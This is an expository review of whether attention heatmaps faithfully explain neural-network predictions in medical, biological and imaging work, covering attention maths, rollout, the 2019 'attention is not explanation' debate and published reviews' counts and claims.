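# Attention heatmaps as explanations in medicine, biology and computer vision since 2021

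## What an attention heatmap is and what the 2019 warnings said

An attention heatmap is a picture that colours the parts of a neural network's input by their attention weights. The parts may be the words of a hospital note, the patches of an X-ray, the genes active in a cell or the residues (amino-acid units) of a protein. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the network mixes one position of the input into its updated representation of another. The network already computes these weights when it makes a prediction, so the heatmap takes almost no extra computation, and researchers in medicine and biology often print it beside the prediction as an explanation. In 2019, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for text, warned that these heatmaps may not show what a prediction depends on. Others in the field disputed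 the warning within months.

### How attention works

A network of this kind represents each position of its input as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. An attention layer updates each vector by mixing in the others. The most widely used version is part of the transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

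A transformer layer multiplies every vector by three matrices learned in training, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the layer takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of every position $j$ and divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. (Without the division, the products of long vectors grow large and training suffers.) That leaves one score $s_{ij}$ per position, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights:

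$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The layer then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation fits on one line:

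$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A heatmap shows the softmax part. It leaves out the $V$ at the end, and a good deal of the trouble starts there.

Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original translation model had eight heads per layer and six layers in the half that reads the input. BERT-base, a much-studied text model, has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, so a passage of 122 tokens (words or pieces of words) produces 144 square tables containing more than two million weights in total. The attention weights don't reflect what the network does between attention steps, when it adds each layer's input back to its output (a residual connection), rescales the vectors, and passes every position through a small feed-forward network.

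Vaswani and colleagues printed some attention pictures in their appendix and wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". They offered this as a side benefit and did not test it.

### Pooling attention and self-attention

People use the word "attention" for two rather different arrangements, and a heatmap means something different in each.

In one of them, attention pools many pieces into a single prediction. Pathology is the standard case: a tissue image is large, and often the only label is a verdict on the whole of it. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, worked with 58 breast-tissue images, each labelled benign or malignant and nothing more. They cut every image into 672 tiles, used a network to turn tile $k$ into a vector $h_k$, and gave that tile the weight

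$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(M h_k)\}}{\sum_j \exp\{w^\top \tanh(M h_j)\}}$$

where the vector $w$ and the matrix $M$ are learned. The weighted sum $z = \sum_k a_k h_k$ then goes to a classifier. There is one list of weights, with one entry per tile, and it sits close to the prediction. The design is still current. *Continual Multiple Instance Learning for Hematologic Disease Diagnosis* (2025) uses the same formula to combine images into one diagnosis of a blood disease. Many text classifiers have the same build, with words in place of tiles, including the ones that Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, tested on hospital records.

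The pathology network encodes each tile separately, so $h_k$ depends only on tile $k$. A text classifier, however, usually runs a recurrent network over the words before applying attention, and this network carries information from word to word. Each word's vector may therefore contain information from much of the sentence, so a large weight on it does not mean that the word itself mattered.

In a transformer's self-attention, every position draws on every other, in every head of every layer, and no single list of weights feeds the prediction. Many classifiers add an extra position, the class token, and base the prediction on its final vector, so heatmaps usually show the class token's row of weights. Vision transformers do the same, with image patches as the other positions. By the upper layers, however, each patch's vector has mixed with the others several times, so a label such as "patch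 17" mostly indicates where the vector started.

### From weights to a picture

Drawing a heatmap from pooling attention involves few decisions, but how to scale the weights is easy to overlook. Ilse and colleagues rescaled them with $a'_k = (a_k - \min a)/(\max a - \min a)$, so the tile with the highest weight always gets full brightness and the tile with the lowest gets none. If 672 tiles share the attention almost evenly, each has a weight of about 0.0015, and a spread from 0.0014 to 0.0016 would still fill the whole colour scale.

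Making a heatmap from a transformer requires many more decisions. The maker has to pick a layer, and then either pick a head or average over all of them. Averaging is convenient, but it can hide differences between cases. For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a 2026 study of why language models break instructions not to use a certain word, reports head-averaged attention to the forbidden word of 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed.

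Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, found that the last layer is a poor choice for a heatmap, even though it is nearest the output. They trained a small transformer (six layers, eight heads) to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the prediction should depend on "key". To measure how much each word mattered, they replaced each one in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. This is a causal test, one that changes the input or the model and observes the effect on the output. In the upper layers, the raw attention weights were nearly uniform and had little relation to the measured changes.

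Their remedy was attention rollout, which combines all the layers into one map. It takes four steps:

1. Average the weights over heads, which leaves one matrix $W$ per layer.
2. Add the identity matrix, to stand for the residual connection that carries each position's own vector forward.
3. Halve the sum so that every row adds up to 1 again: $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$.
4. Multiply the matrices of all layers together, from last to first.

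An invented case with two words and two layers shows how rollout can change which word ranks higher for the same model and input. Suppose that in the top layer word 1 has weights of 0.4 on itself and 0.6 on word 2. A last-layer heatmap would rank word 2 higher. Step 3 turns this row into (0.7, 0.3). Let the adjusted rows of the layer below be (0.6, 0.4) for word 1 and (0.3, 0.7) for word 2. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51 for word 1 and 0.49 for word 2, so rollout ranks word 1 slightly higher.

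In Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment, rollout matched the word-replacement scores much better than raw weights did. The table shows the average rank correlation between each kind of map and those scores over 2,000 sentences, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
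| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The respectable last-layer correlation of 0.71 comes from a small model on a grammar task. Rollout's advantage over raw weights nearly vanished on a larger pretrained model that judged the sentiment of film reviews. There, the two researchers compared the maps with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input. The last-layer correlation was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights, both close to zero. The researchers urged caution because the method rests on "many simplifying assumptions".

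In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out that those assumptions leave out the values, the output matrix that follows them, the normalisation and the feed-forward networks. They also note that if the rows of a rollout matrix become similar, the map is almost the same for every position. In the two-word case, the adjusted rows differ by 0.6 in the top layer and 0.3 in the lower one, but by only 0.18 once the two layers are multiplied. The rows also converged with depth in the transformers they trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. Multiplication alone can cause this convergence, so a few columns that stand out in every row are not in themselves evidence that the model learned anything about them. Biccari and colleagues use rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads and decline to call it a faithful account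 of the model.

Rollout nevertheless spread from text to vision models, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) recounts. It has a further limitation there because its formula doesn't refer to a class. If a model rates a scan 60% pneumonia and 30% oedema, the rollout map is the same for both. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) presents a class-specific alternative that adds gradients and relevance scores to the calculation. The resulting map no longer shows attention weights alone, and the method is closer to other attribution methods, which score each part of the input for its importance to one prediction.

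For a single input, BERT-base can produce 144 single-head maps for the class token, twelve layer averages and a rollout, and the choice of colour scale adds further variation. Nothing in the model identifies one of these maps as the explanation. If a researcher looks through several and publishes the one that makes medical sense, its agreement with medical knowledge reflects that selection and may not show how the model reached its prediction.

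### Why a weight is not a contribution

Suppose a model pools two words into a score, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose also that the value of the first word, taken at full strength, would add 0.1 to the score, and the value of the second would add 5. The contributions are then

- first word: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- second word: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The second word supplies about 85% of the total, but the heatmap colours the first word nine times as strongly. The heatmap also doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the score. If the second value were −5, the second word would lower the score by 0.5, but the heatmap would look the same because attention weights are never negative. A bright region on a scan may therefore be evidence against the model's diagnosis.

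The numbers are invented, but real models have something like this gap. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of an attention head as a sum of terms $\alpha f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the value of a token after the output matrix has acted on it. They measured the length of each term instead of reading off $\alpha$. In BERT, the separator token that marks the end of a passage gets very large weights, which had puzzled earlier researchers because changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the token's vectors $f(x)$ tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the resulting terms are small. Full stops and commas behave similarly.

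The relationship is weaker for ordinary words, where the correlation between weight and vector length was only −0.06. Within a typical head, the lengths varied by about a fifth around their average. A fifty-fold difference like the one in the invented case would be extreme, though in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare words (length had a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank), while the weights showed no such pattern. A map of BERT's weights therefore misses the main way these heads reduce the influence of words like "the".

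### Faithful and plausible

Critics and defenders of heatmaps both use the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out clearly in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. It can be either one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought explanations that are plausible but unfaithful might be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and takes it for the model's real grounds.

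Two of their rules for testing faithfulness matter a great deal in medicine and biology. People should not judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who could tell whether a map matched the model's workings would not need the map. They also should not judge it against human labels, because a model can be right for reasons no expert would accept, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too. Ilse and colleagues called their pathology maps reliable after seeing that the bright tiles in colon tissue largely coincided with the cells that experts had marked. This overlap shows that the maps are plausible. It would be surprising if the model ignored those tiles, but the comparison does not measure whether it used them.

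Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it unproductive for critics to keep presenting inputs where an explanation fails, since every explanation simplifies and such inputs can always be found. They wanted researchers to measure the degree of faithfulness for a given model and task. But according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that uses the same two terms, the available measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem.

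### The exchange of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on models for text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these models pooled the output of a recurrent network.

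Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients, with an average rank correlation between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the dataset. With a much simpler encoder that treats each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, which fits the suspicion that recurrent networks mix information across words before attention is applied. Randomly shuffling the weights often left the prediction almost unchanged, as did replacing them with weights chosen to be as different as possible from the originals. One negative film review kept its score of 0.01 whether the attention fell on "waste" or on "was". Among the exceptions was a model that detected diabetes in discharge summaries, where moving the attention did change the answer, probably because a few telltale words determined it. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not ground truth. *Is Attention Interpretable?*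 (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reached a milder conclusion, that attention predicts importance noisily and is not a fail-safe guide to it.

In August, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had edited the weights by hand, one text at a time, whereas a real model computes them with a component trained together with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the actual weights are not meaningless just because other weights would give the same answer. Attention, they wrote, offers "an explanation; not the explanation". They also pointed out that on some of the datasets, a model with all its attention weights fixed at the same value did about as well as one with learned attention, so tests on those datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's answers.

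Their own test was stricter. They trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the new models' weights could not differ from the original's as much as the hand-edited ones had. They then tested the weights in a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, the classifier had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with weights from one of the new models and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. On a second medical task, telling chronic from acute anaemia, the new model's weights worked just as well as the original's.

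The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should caution anyone seeking the one faithful explanation from attention. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, similarly interpreted the reply as weakening the claim that attention is not explanation without showing that it is.

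Neither 2019 paper tested a transformer, and neither did Wen and colleagues. They did, however, compare scoring rules for pooling attention by how well the ranking of the weights followed the information that each position held about the output. The additive rule used in the pathology formula above did best, ahead of the scaled dot-product rule that transformers use.

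## How common the practice is and how reviewers have judged it

Researchers in medical AI kept using attention heatmaps after the 2019 exchange. In four reviews that give counts, the share of papers involving attention ranges from about 15% to 62%, depending on which papers the reviewers collected and what they counted. Reviewers still disagreed about the maps' value in 2026, when a broad endorsement and a pointed caution were published two months apart.

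### Counts from clinical work

Two of the reviews cover software that reads medical text. In *From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) searched four databases for papers on health records published between January 2018 and December 2022. Their keywords returned 4,147 papers, of which 42 remained after they narrowed the set to work on explanation, removed duplicates and screened the rest. Attention was the most common method, used in 11 of the 42 papers. Feature importance was second, with eight papers, and five used knowledge graphs, which store medical facts as a network of linked concepts.

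Amjad, Ashraf and colleagues, in *Attention-Based Explainability Approaches in Healthcare Natural Language Processing*, looked at the same kind of software over the same five years. They found 26 papers, 16 of which used attention. Most of the models they describe assign standard diagnosis codes to a hospital stay from its notes, a task called medical coding. A typical model learns a separate set of attention weights for each code (label-wise attention). A note coded for both diabetes and pneumonia therefore comes with two heatmaps, and a human coder can check the highlighted words for each code.

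The other two reviews are broader. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) covers 62 studies of software that advises clinicians on diagnosis, risk or treatment. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Shiddik, 2026) covers 70 studies from across healthcare.

| Review | Search window | Papers | With attention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amjad and colleagues | 2018 to 2022 | 26 | 16 | 62% |
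| Huang and colleagues | January 2018 to December 2022 | 42 | 11 | 26% |
| Abbas and colleagues | January 2018 to May 2025 | 62 | 9, 11 or 18 | 15%, 18% or 29% |
| Shiddik | 2017 to 2025 | 70 | 14 | 20% |

The review by Abbas and colleagues contains three different counts of studies using attention. Its frequency table gives nine, while its list of all 62 studies shows eleven. Another table, which splits the methods by type of data, adds up to 18, with 14 of those under text and genomics. Part of the excess might come from studies that combine several types of data and are counted more than once. But only one attention study in the full list is plainly about text (medical dialogues), while five concern heart rhythms or brain signals. Eleven is probably the safest figure because readers can check it study by study.

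The two reviews cover the same subject and the same years, but their figures differ widely, at 62% and 26%. Amjad and colleagues drew a small set from two databases with three search terms, and the ten papers they set aside relied on explanations that doctors or the researchers themselves had supplied. Huang and colleagues accepted more kinds of explanation, including two-dimensional plots of word vectors and hand-built features. Both sets include HLAN, a coding model by Dong and colleagues, and G-Coder, by Teng and colleagues, so adding eleven and sixteen would count some papers twice.

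In both broad reviews, attention is used less often than three other methods. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs with a formula from game theory, was the most common (22 of 62 studies in one review and 38 of 70 in the other). Next came LIME, which varies the input slightly and fits a simple model to the results, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw heatmaps for image networks. Attention probably ranks lower partly because these reviews include many models without it. About a quarter of Shiddik's studies used decision trees or related models, which have no attention weights.

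Shiddik's 20% doesn't mean that one in five medical applications uses attention, either. Of the twelve studies Shiddik describes individually, five are reviews or surveys, and a sixth, by Ghassemi and colleagues, critiques interpretability in clinical models.

A fifth review, *A Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (Bharati, Mondal and Podder, 2023), gives no usable count. It covers January 2012 to February 2022 and summarises 110 papers, with a category for attention. That category includes Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM computes its maps from gradients and works on networks without attention weights. The review also wrongly expands CAM (class activation mapping) as "complementary and alternative medicine".

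### What the counts leave open

These figures do not show how many papers claimed that their heatmaps were faithful. A paper is counted in the attention column whether its argument depends on the maps or it only includes one in passing. The column can even include papers that provide evidence against the method. Huang and colleagues cite one of their eleven attention papers to support the statement that attention weights do not correlate linearly with a model's output.

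Attention is also hard to compare with other methods. SHAP scores require a separate calculation, so a researcher who reports them has chosen to compute them. Attention weights already exist in any model with an attention layer, so a reviewer has to judge whether the layer is there to explain the prediction or to improve it. Amjad and colleagues identified attention papers by looking at the architectures, which is a reasonable way to find models with attention but a poor guide to what their makers claimed.

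These percentages also cover only papers about explanation. The 26% in Huang and colleagues' review is a share of the 42 papers selected from an initial 4,147, so the share of all medical text models that come with heatmaps could be much lower. Publication counts may also be a poor guide to what happens in hospitals. Abbas and colleagues found only three studies that had put a prototype into a clinical dashboard or records system.

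The counts also don't measure the effect of the 2019 warnings. Huang and colleagues found that the use of attention rose rapidly in 2021 and 2022, overtaking the other methods. But transformers became the dominant kind of model in their sample during the same two years, and the total number of papers was growing. Isolating the effect of the warnings would require comparing what authors wrote about their maps before and after 2019, which a count of methods doesn't include.

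Only three of the 42 papers that Huang and colleagues reviewed evaluated their explanations. One used a quantitative index of explainability, but that paper did not use attention. The other two were HLAN, whose developers judged the explanations themselves, and G-Coder, whose developers asked clinicians to judge them. These human judgements of how the explanations looked were the only evaluations that Huang and colleagues found among the eleven attention papers. They bear on whether the maps are plausible, which is separate from whether they are faithful, and on this evidence none of the eleven papers had measured faithfulness.

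Abbas and colleagues report a better record, with 16 of their 62 studies assessing fidelity, another name for faithfulness. Their selection rules probably raised this share. They looked for studies that evaluated interpretability, usability or trust, and excluded any that scored below five on a ten-point checklist, which included a point for evaluating fidelity. Even so, about three quarters of the studies did not assess fidelity. The review doesn't break the 16 down by method, so it is unclear how many, if any, were about attention.

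Some authors seem to have treated drawing an attention map as a way of evaluating it. Amjad and colleagues' table of how researchers evaluated their explanations lists "Visualization of attention weights" for two of the coding models.

### Reviews that endorse attention

Shiddik credits attention, together with SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, with having "significantly improved the comprehension of complex machine learning models", but also notes that the field has no standard measure of interpretability. Without such a measure, it is hard to know how anyone established the improvement.

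Abbas and colleagues write that attention mechanisms "inherently offer interpretability by design", but add that the output can be opaque without further visualisation and that clinicians may need an extra layer of interpretation to make sense of a self-attention map. Bharati and colleagues also hold that attention aids interpretability, and the main drawbacks they name are information overload and warning fatigue. These reservations concern how well readers can understand and use the maps. Even a clear map shown at the right moment could highlight words that the prediction did not depend on.

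Abbas and colleagues are much more careful elsewhere in their review than in their "by design" remark. They propose a framework for matching explanations to clinical tasks, based partly on the assumption that an explanation must be faithful to be useful, though faithfulness alone is not enough. They recommend attention for monitoring patients over time, provided that researchers check how the explanation behaves when the input changes. They also hypothesize, and leave for others to test, that attention or counterfactual timelines (which show how a different course of events would have changed the output) will give more consistent decisions than a fixed list of scores.

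Amjad and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark exists for checking whether an explanation is correct, and that the evaluations in their sample are not comparable. As a substitute, they propose assuming that the model with the highest F1 score (a measure of how well it assigns the codes) has picked out the best features, and concluding that its attention scores explain its results better.

F1 does not measure how well an attention heatmap explains a model's predictions, because it scores the output of the whole model, and the attention weights are only one part of that model. If heatmaps were judged by F1, a model with equal attention weights would rate about as highly as one with learned attention on some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's datasets, although its heatmap would be one flat colour.

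The problem is worse when the scores come from different datasets. Amjad and colleagues list an F1 of 92.1 (out of 100) for a model on Chinese hospital records and 64.1 for HLAN on MIMIC-III, a database from an American hospital. The Chinese records may have been easier to code, or the task may have involved fewer codes, but neither explanation would help a doctor judge the quality of the heatmaps.

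### What "interpretable by design" takes for granted

Much of the endorsement depends on classifying attention as interpretable. Huang and colleagues follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in separating interpretable AI, models that people can understand directly, from explainable AI, methods that explain a model after training. They classify attention as interpretable, and SHAP and LIME as explainable. Under this classification, the growing use of attention looks like progress towards models that people can understand, and Huang and colleagues do report a trend towards interpretable AI.

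The standard example of a model that is interpretable by design is a linear one, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, and setting that input to zero changes the score by exactly the same amount. A person who reads the coefficients and the inputs therefore knows everything the model does. Attention pooling produces a score that looks similar,

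$$s = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the amount that position $i$ would add at full weight. The difference is that each $\alpha_i$ comes out of a softmax and so depends on all the other positions.

In the earlier two-word example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the total score is 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59. If we delete the first word and the second word's vector stays the same, the second word receives all the attention and the score rises to 5. The first word contributed 0.09, but deleting it raises the score by 4.41 because it had been keeping attention away from the second word. In a linear model, those two numbers would be equal in size. Here they differ about fifty-fold and disagree on whether the first word raises or lowers the score, and neither corresponds to the 0.9 on the heatmap.

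Attention weights are part of the model's design, but they don't show on their own what the model does with an input. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) describes researchers as deeply split over explanations that come from a model's own parts. Supporters expect such explanations to be faithful. Opponents doubt that being part of the model guarantees this, and prefer methods that can be applied to any model.

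### Noting the dispute and recommending attention anyway

Huang and colleagues acknowledge the dispute. They write that a heatmap shows what a model "looks at" but not necessarily how it interprets that information, and that attention weights do not correlate linearly with outcomes. They say these two limitations "currently compromise" attention as a form of interpretable AI. A few paragraphs later, they write that attention heatmaps can highlight the parts of an image and a text that most influenced a decision. Their conclusion calls using attention to combine and interpret several kinds of data "a major opportunity".

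Their wording of the problem may make this easier. If weights merely fail to correlate *linearly* with outcomes, the relation might still be strong but curved, and a better way of reading the weights could recover it. Jain and Wallace's finding was more damaging because they reported weak rank correlations, which don't require a linear relation to be strong.

Huang and colleagues suggest that feeding a model images, text, genetic data and clinical history together, and using attention to see what mattered in each, can offer insights beyond those of a text-only heatmap. A chest X-ray and its report would each have a map, so a doctor could notice if the highlighted patch and the highlighted phrase referred to different lungs. But adding an image does not change how an attention weight relates to the model's output. If the text map is unfaithful, the image map may be too, and agreement between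 them would not show that the model relied on either the patch or the phrase.

Still, the review by Huang and colleagues is useful to critics of attention. They found that only three of 42 papers evaluated their explanations, and they call for systematic evaluation and benchmarks. However, they make their recommendation without waiting for the results.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, though they too list attention among the by-design methods. They call its validity and reliability as an explanation "debatable" and cite papers from both sides of the 2019 exchange. They also note that advanced models still use attention, naming Enformer, which predicts gene activity from DNA sequence, and Geneformer, whose developers inspected attention to see how the model represents networks of genes.

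They advise using attention alongside other methods, arguing that a single method can mislead because different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. They commend Enformer's developers for also computing gradients and measuring the effect of changing the input (perturbation scores).

Biologists do not agree on what to plot, so the "attention scores" in two papers can be quite different quantities. According to Chen and colleagues, Enformer's developers averaged the weights over every head and layer. The developers of C.Origami, which predicts how DNA folds inside the cell nucleus, averaged over the heads separately for each layer, and the Nucleotide Transformer's developers examined each head individually.

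Chen and colleagues also worry that authors tend to show their best examples, often without meaning to mislead, so readers see only the regions where a map agrees with known biology. They propose scoring the whole dataset and reporting the important features that make no sense as well as those that do. They also want researchers to check whether the results hold up across repeated runs or in a second dataset.

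Chen and colleagues define faithfulness by reference to the model, much as Jacovi and Goldberg do. But when methods conflict, they suggest assessing faithfulness by comparing each explanation with real data or expert knowledge. That comparison tests whether a map matches biology rather than whether it reflects how the model makes its predictions. A map would pass if some attention heads picked out well-known binding sites, even if the model reached its predictions by a shortcut. They suggest this comparison because many of the usual tests need synthetic data with a known rule built in, and synthetic data miss much of the complexity of real biology. A causal test on the trained model avoids this problem because it works with real inputs.

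### Reviews that advise caution

The plainest warning in medicine, and one of the earliest, comes from Jin and colleagues, who "caution against the direct interpretation of attention as an element's contributions to the prediction". They wrote this while describing attention as routine in models that use health records to predict heart failure, sepsis or death in intensive care.

RETAIN, a well-known model, gives one set of weights to a patient's visits and another to the variables recorded at each visit. Jin and colleagues list as a problem that it mixes information before applying attention, so a large weight on a patient's March visit may partly reflect an admission in January. They consider this problem worse in a model of health records built entirely from attention.

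The survey recommends occlusion-style checks, which change the inputs that an explanation marks as important and test whether the prediction changes. But the survey isn't entirely consistent. Its introduction names RETAIN, along with LIME and SHAP, among methods that produce good explanations without a loss of performance. A reader looking for a method could easily rely on that sentence and stop before reaching the warning.

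*A comprehensive survey of computer vision methods for spatial transcriptomics* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Spatial transcriptomics measures which genes are active at each location in a slice of tissue. The measurement is expensive, so researchers train models to predict it from an ordinary microscope image, often for hundreds of genes at once. An attention map is supposed to show which features of the tissue led to a prediction. It therefore has to be specific to the gene being predicted, so the map for a gene active in immune cells ought to differ from the map for one active in connective tissue.

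Zhu and colleagues report that attention varies more between layers than between genes. In HisToGene, an early transformer of this type, the shallow layers attend to the shapes of nearby cells and the deeper ones to the wider tissue. The bright regions may therefore show where the tissue is generally informative, whichever gene the model is predicting. Zhu and colleagues call attention maps "informative" but do not think the maps alone can support gene-level interpretation.

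The objection also applies to gradient-based heatmaps. Zhu and colleagues describe a study in which Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical for different genes, including CD4 and PDGFRA, which have distinct patterns in tissue. Switching from attention to gradients would not have solved the problem in that case. They contrast this with HE2RNA, whose developers made a separate heatmap for each gene and compared some of them with an antibody stain of the tissue. For a group of genes that mark T cells, the correlation was 0.51. This moderate agreement is evidence more about where the genes are active than about how the model works, but the maps were specific enough to test.

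In ophthalmology, Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara (2026) raise the causal objection in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* that "a model can attend to a region without relying on it". Their review covers work from 2020 to 2026 and, as a narrative review, gives no count of papers. Several of the studies it describes report that a vision transformer's attention corresponds to diseased areas of the retina. Oladele and colleagues treat a map that highlights a plausible lesion as a hypothesis about the model that still has to be tested.

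They use Grad-CAM maps for glaucoma to explain why agreement with experts is such weak evidence. Doctors look for glaucoma at the optic nerve head, where the disease enlarges a central hollow called the cup, so a heatmap centred there will look right to them. But the model might have detected either the enlarged cup or something else that coincides with the same region, such as a trace of the scanner or a pattern in how people labelled the images. The heatmap would be the same in either case and would agree with the expert's annotation.

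Oladele and colleagues see more promise in two other kinds of explanation. Concept-based methods test whether a clinical idea such as cup size governs the prediction, and counterfactual methods look for the smallest change to an image that would reverse it. Both at least address what determines the decision. But Oladele and colleagues do not present either as a proven replacement, and they describe the evidence on explanation in eye disease as narrow, with most reported successes resting on a single study or disease.

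## The case for showing attention maps

Researchers defend attention maps on three grounds. Some argue that attention weights directly explain the model's calculation because they are part of it. Others use the maps to find hypotheses rather than to explain individual predictions, then check those hypotheses with experiments or databases. The most modest defence is that a map helps if it directs a reader to the right passage or region, even if it doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction.

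### Attention as part of the model

*Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) describes the intuition behind defending attention as a built-in explanation, then tests it on synthetic data. Because attention takes a weighted average, "it feels natural" that the weights should show how much each part of the input matters. Defenders can also contrast attention with LIME, which explains a model using a simpler stand-in that may be wrong about it. Attention weights avoid that risk because the heatmap shows the values the network itself multiplied by.

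Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, gave this idea an unusually careful form. They wanted to predict heart failure from a patient's past visits with the accuracy of a recurrent network and the readability of a list of risk factors. In a standard attention model, they noted, a recurrent network passes information between visits before the weights apply, which "hinders interpretation". So they moved the recurrent part:

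1. RETAIN turns the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at visit $j$ into a vector $v_j$, using a single matrix and no information from other visits.
2. A recurrent network runs through the visits from latest to earliest and gives each one an attention weight $\alpha_j$.
3. A second recurrent network gives each visit a list $\beta_j$ of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each entry of $v_j$.
4. The model multiplies $v_j$ by $\alpha_j$ and, entry by entry, by $\beta_j$. It adds up the results for all visits and applies a linear layer to get a score, which it converts into a probability.

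Once the weights are set, everything up to the score is linear. Apart from a constant, the score therefore divides exactly into one term for each code at each visit:

$$\omega_{jk} = \alpha_j\, w^\top(\beta_j \odot e_k)\,x_{jk}$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is 1 if visit $j$ includes code $k$ and 0 otherwise, $e_k$ is the vector for that code, $w$ holds the weights of the final layer, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula avoids two faults of a raw heatmap, since it uses the vector as well as its attention weight and its result can be negative. Choi and colleagues warn that $\alpha_j$ alone shows which visit was influential "but not why", and they plotted $\omega$ for individual codes. RETAIN is therefore a poor precedent for papers that plot only the attention weights.

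Making RETAIN readable did not make it less accurate. On the heart failure task, RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both had an AUROC of 0.871, while logistic regression, a simple linear model, had 0.790. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance.

The evidence for interpretability came from a single patient, whose early visits were for skin problems and later ones for heart disease. The skin codes contributed little to the prediction, as one would hope. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%, which they took as a sign that the model uses the sequence of events. They were right, but the fall also exposes a limit of the contribution formula. The reversed record contains the same codes with the same vectors, so the whole fall came from changes in $\alpha$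 and $\beta$, which the formula treats as fixed. As in the earlier two-word example, a code's contribution therefore need not equal the effect of removing it. Jin and colleagues are therefore right that RETAIN mixes information between visits in the weights, although the visit vectors stay separate.

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, applied built-in attention to hospital notes. Their model, CAML, computes separate attention weights for each of nearly 9,000 diagnosis and procedure codes. Each weight applies to a vector that covers only ten neighbouring words, so a large weight corresponds to a short, identifiable passage. A later paper on medical coding, *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text* (2021), requires a model to have "explainable internal mechanics" as well as explained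 outputs.

In imaging, the case for attention maps often rests on the architecture alone. Cantone, Marrocco and colleagues (2023) compared 33 networks in *Convolutional Networks and Transformers for Mammography Classification* and wrote that transformers are "intrinsically able to support explanations" through their attention weights. They also listed as a limitation that they had not tested their models' explainability.

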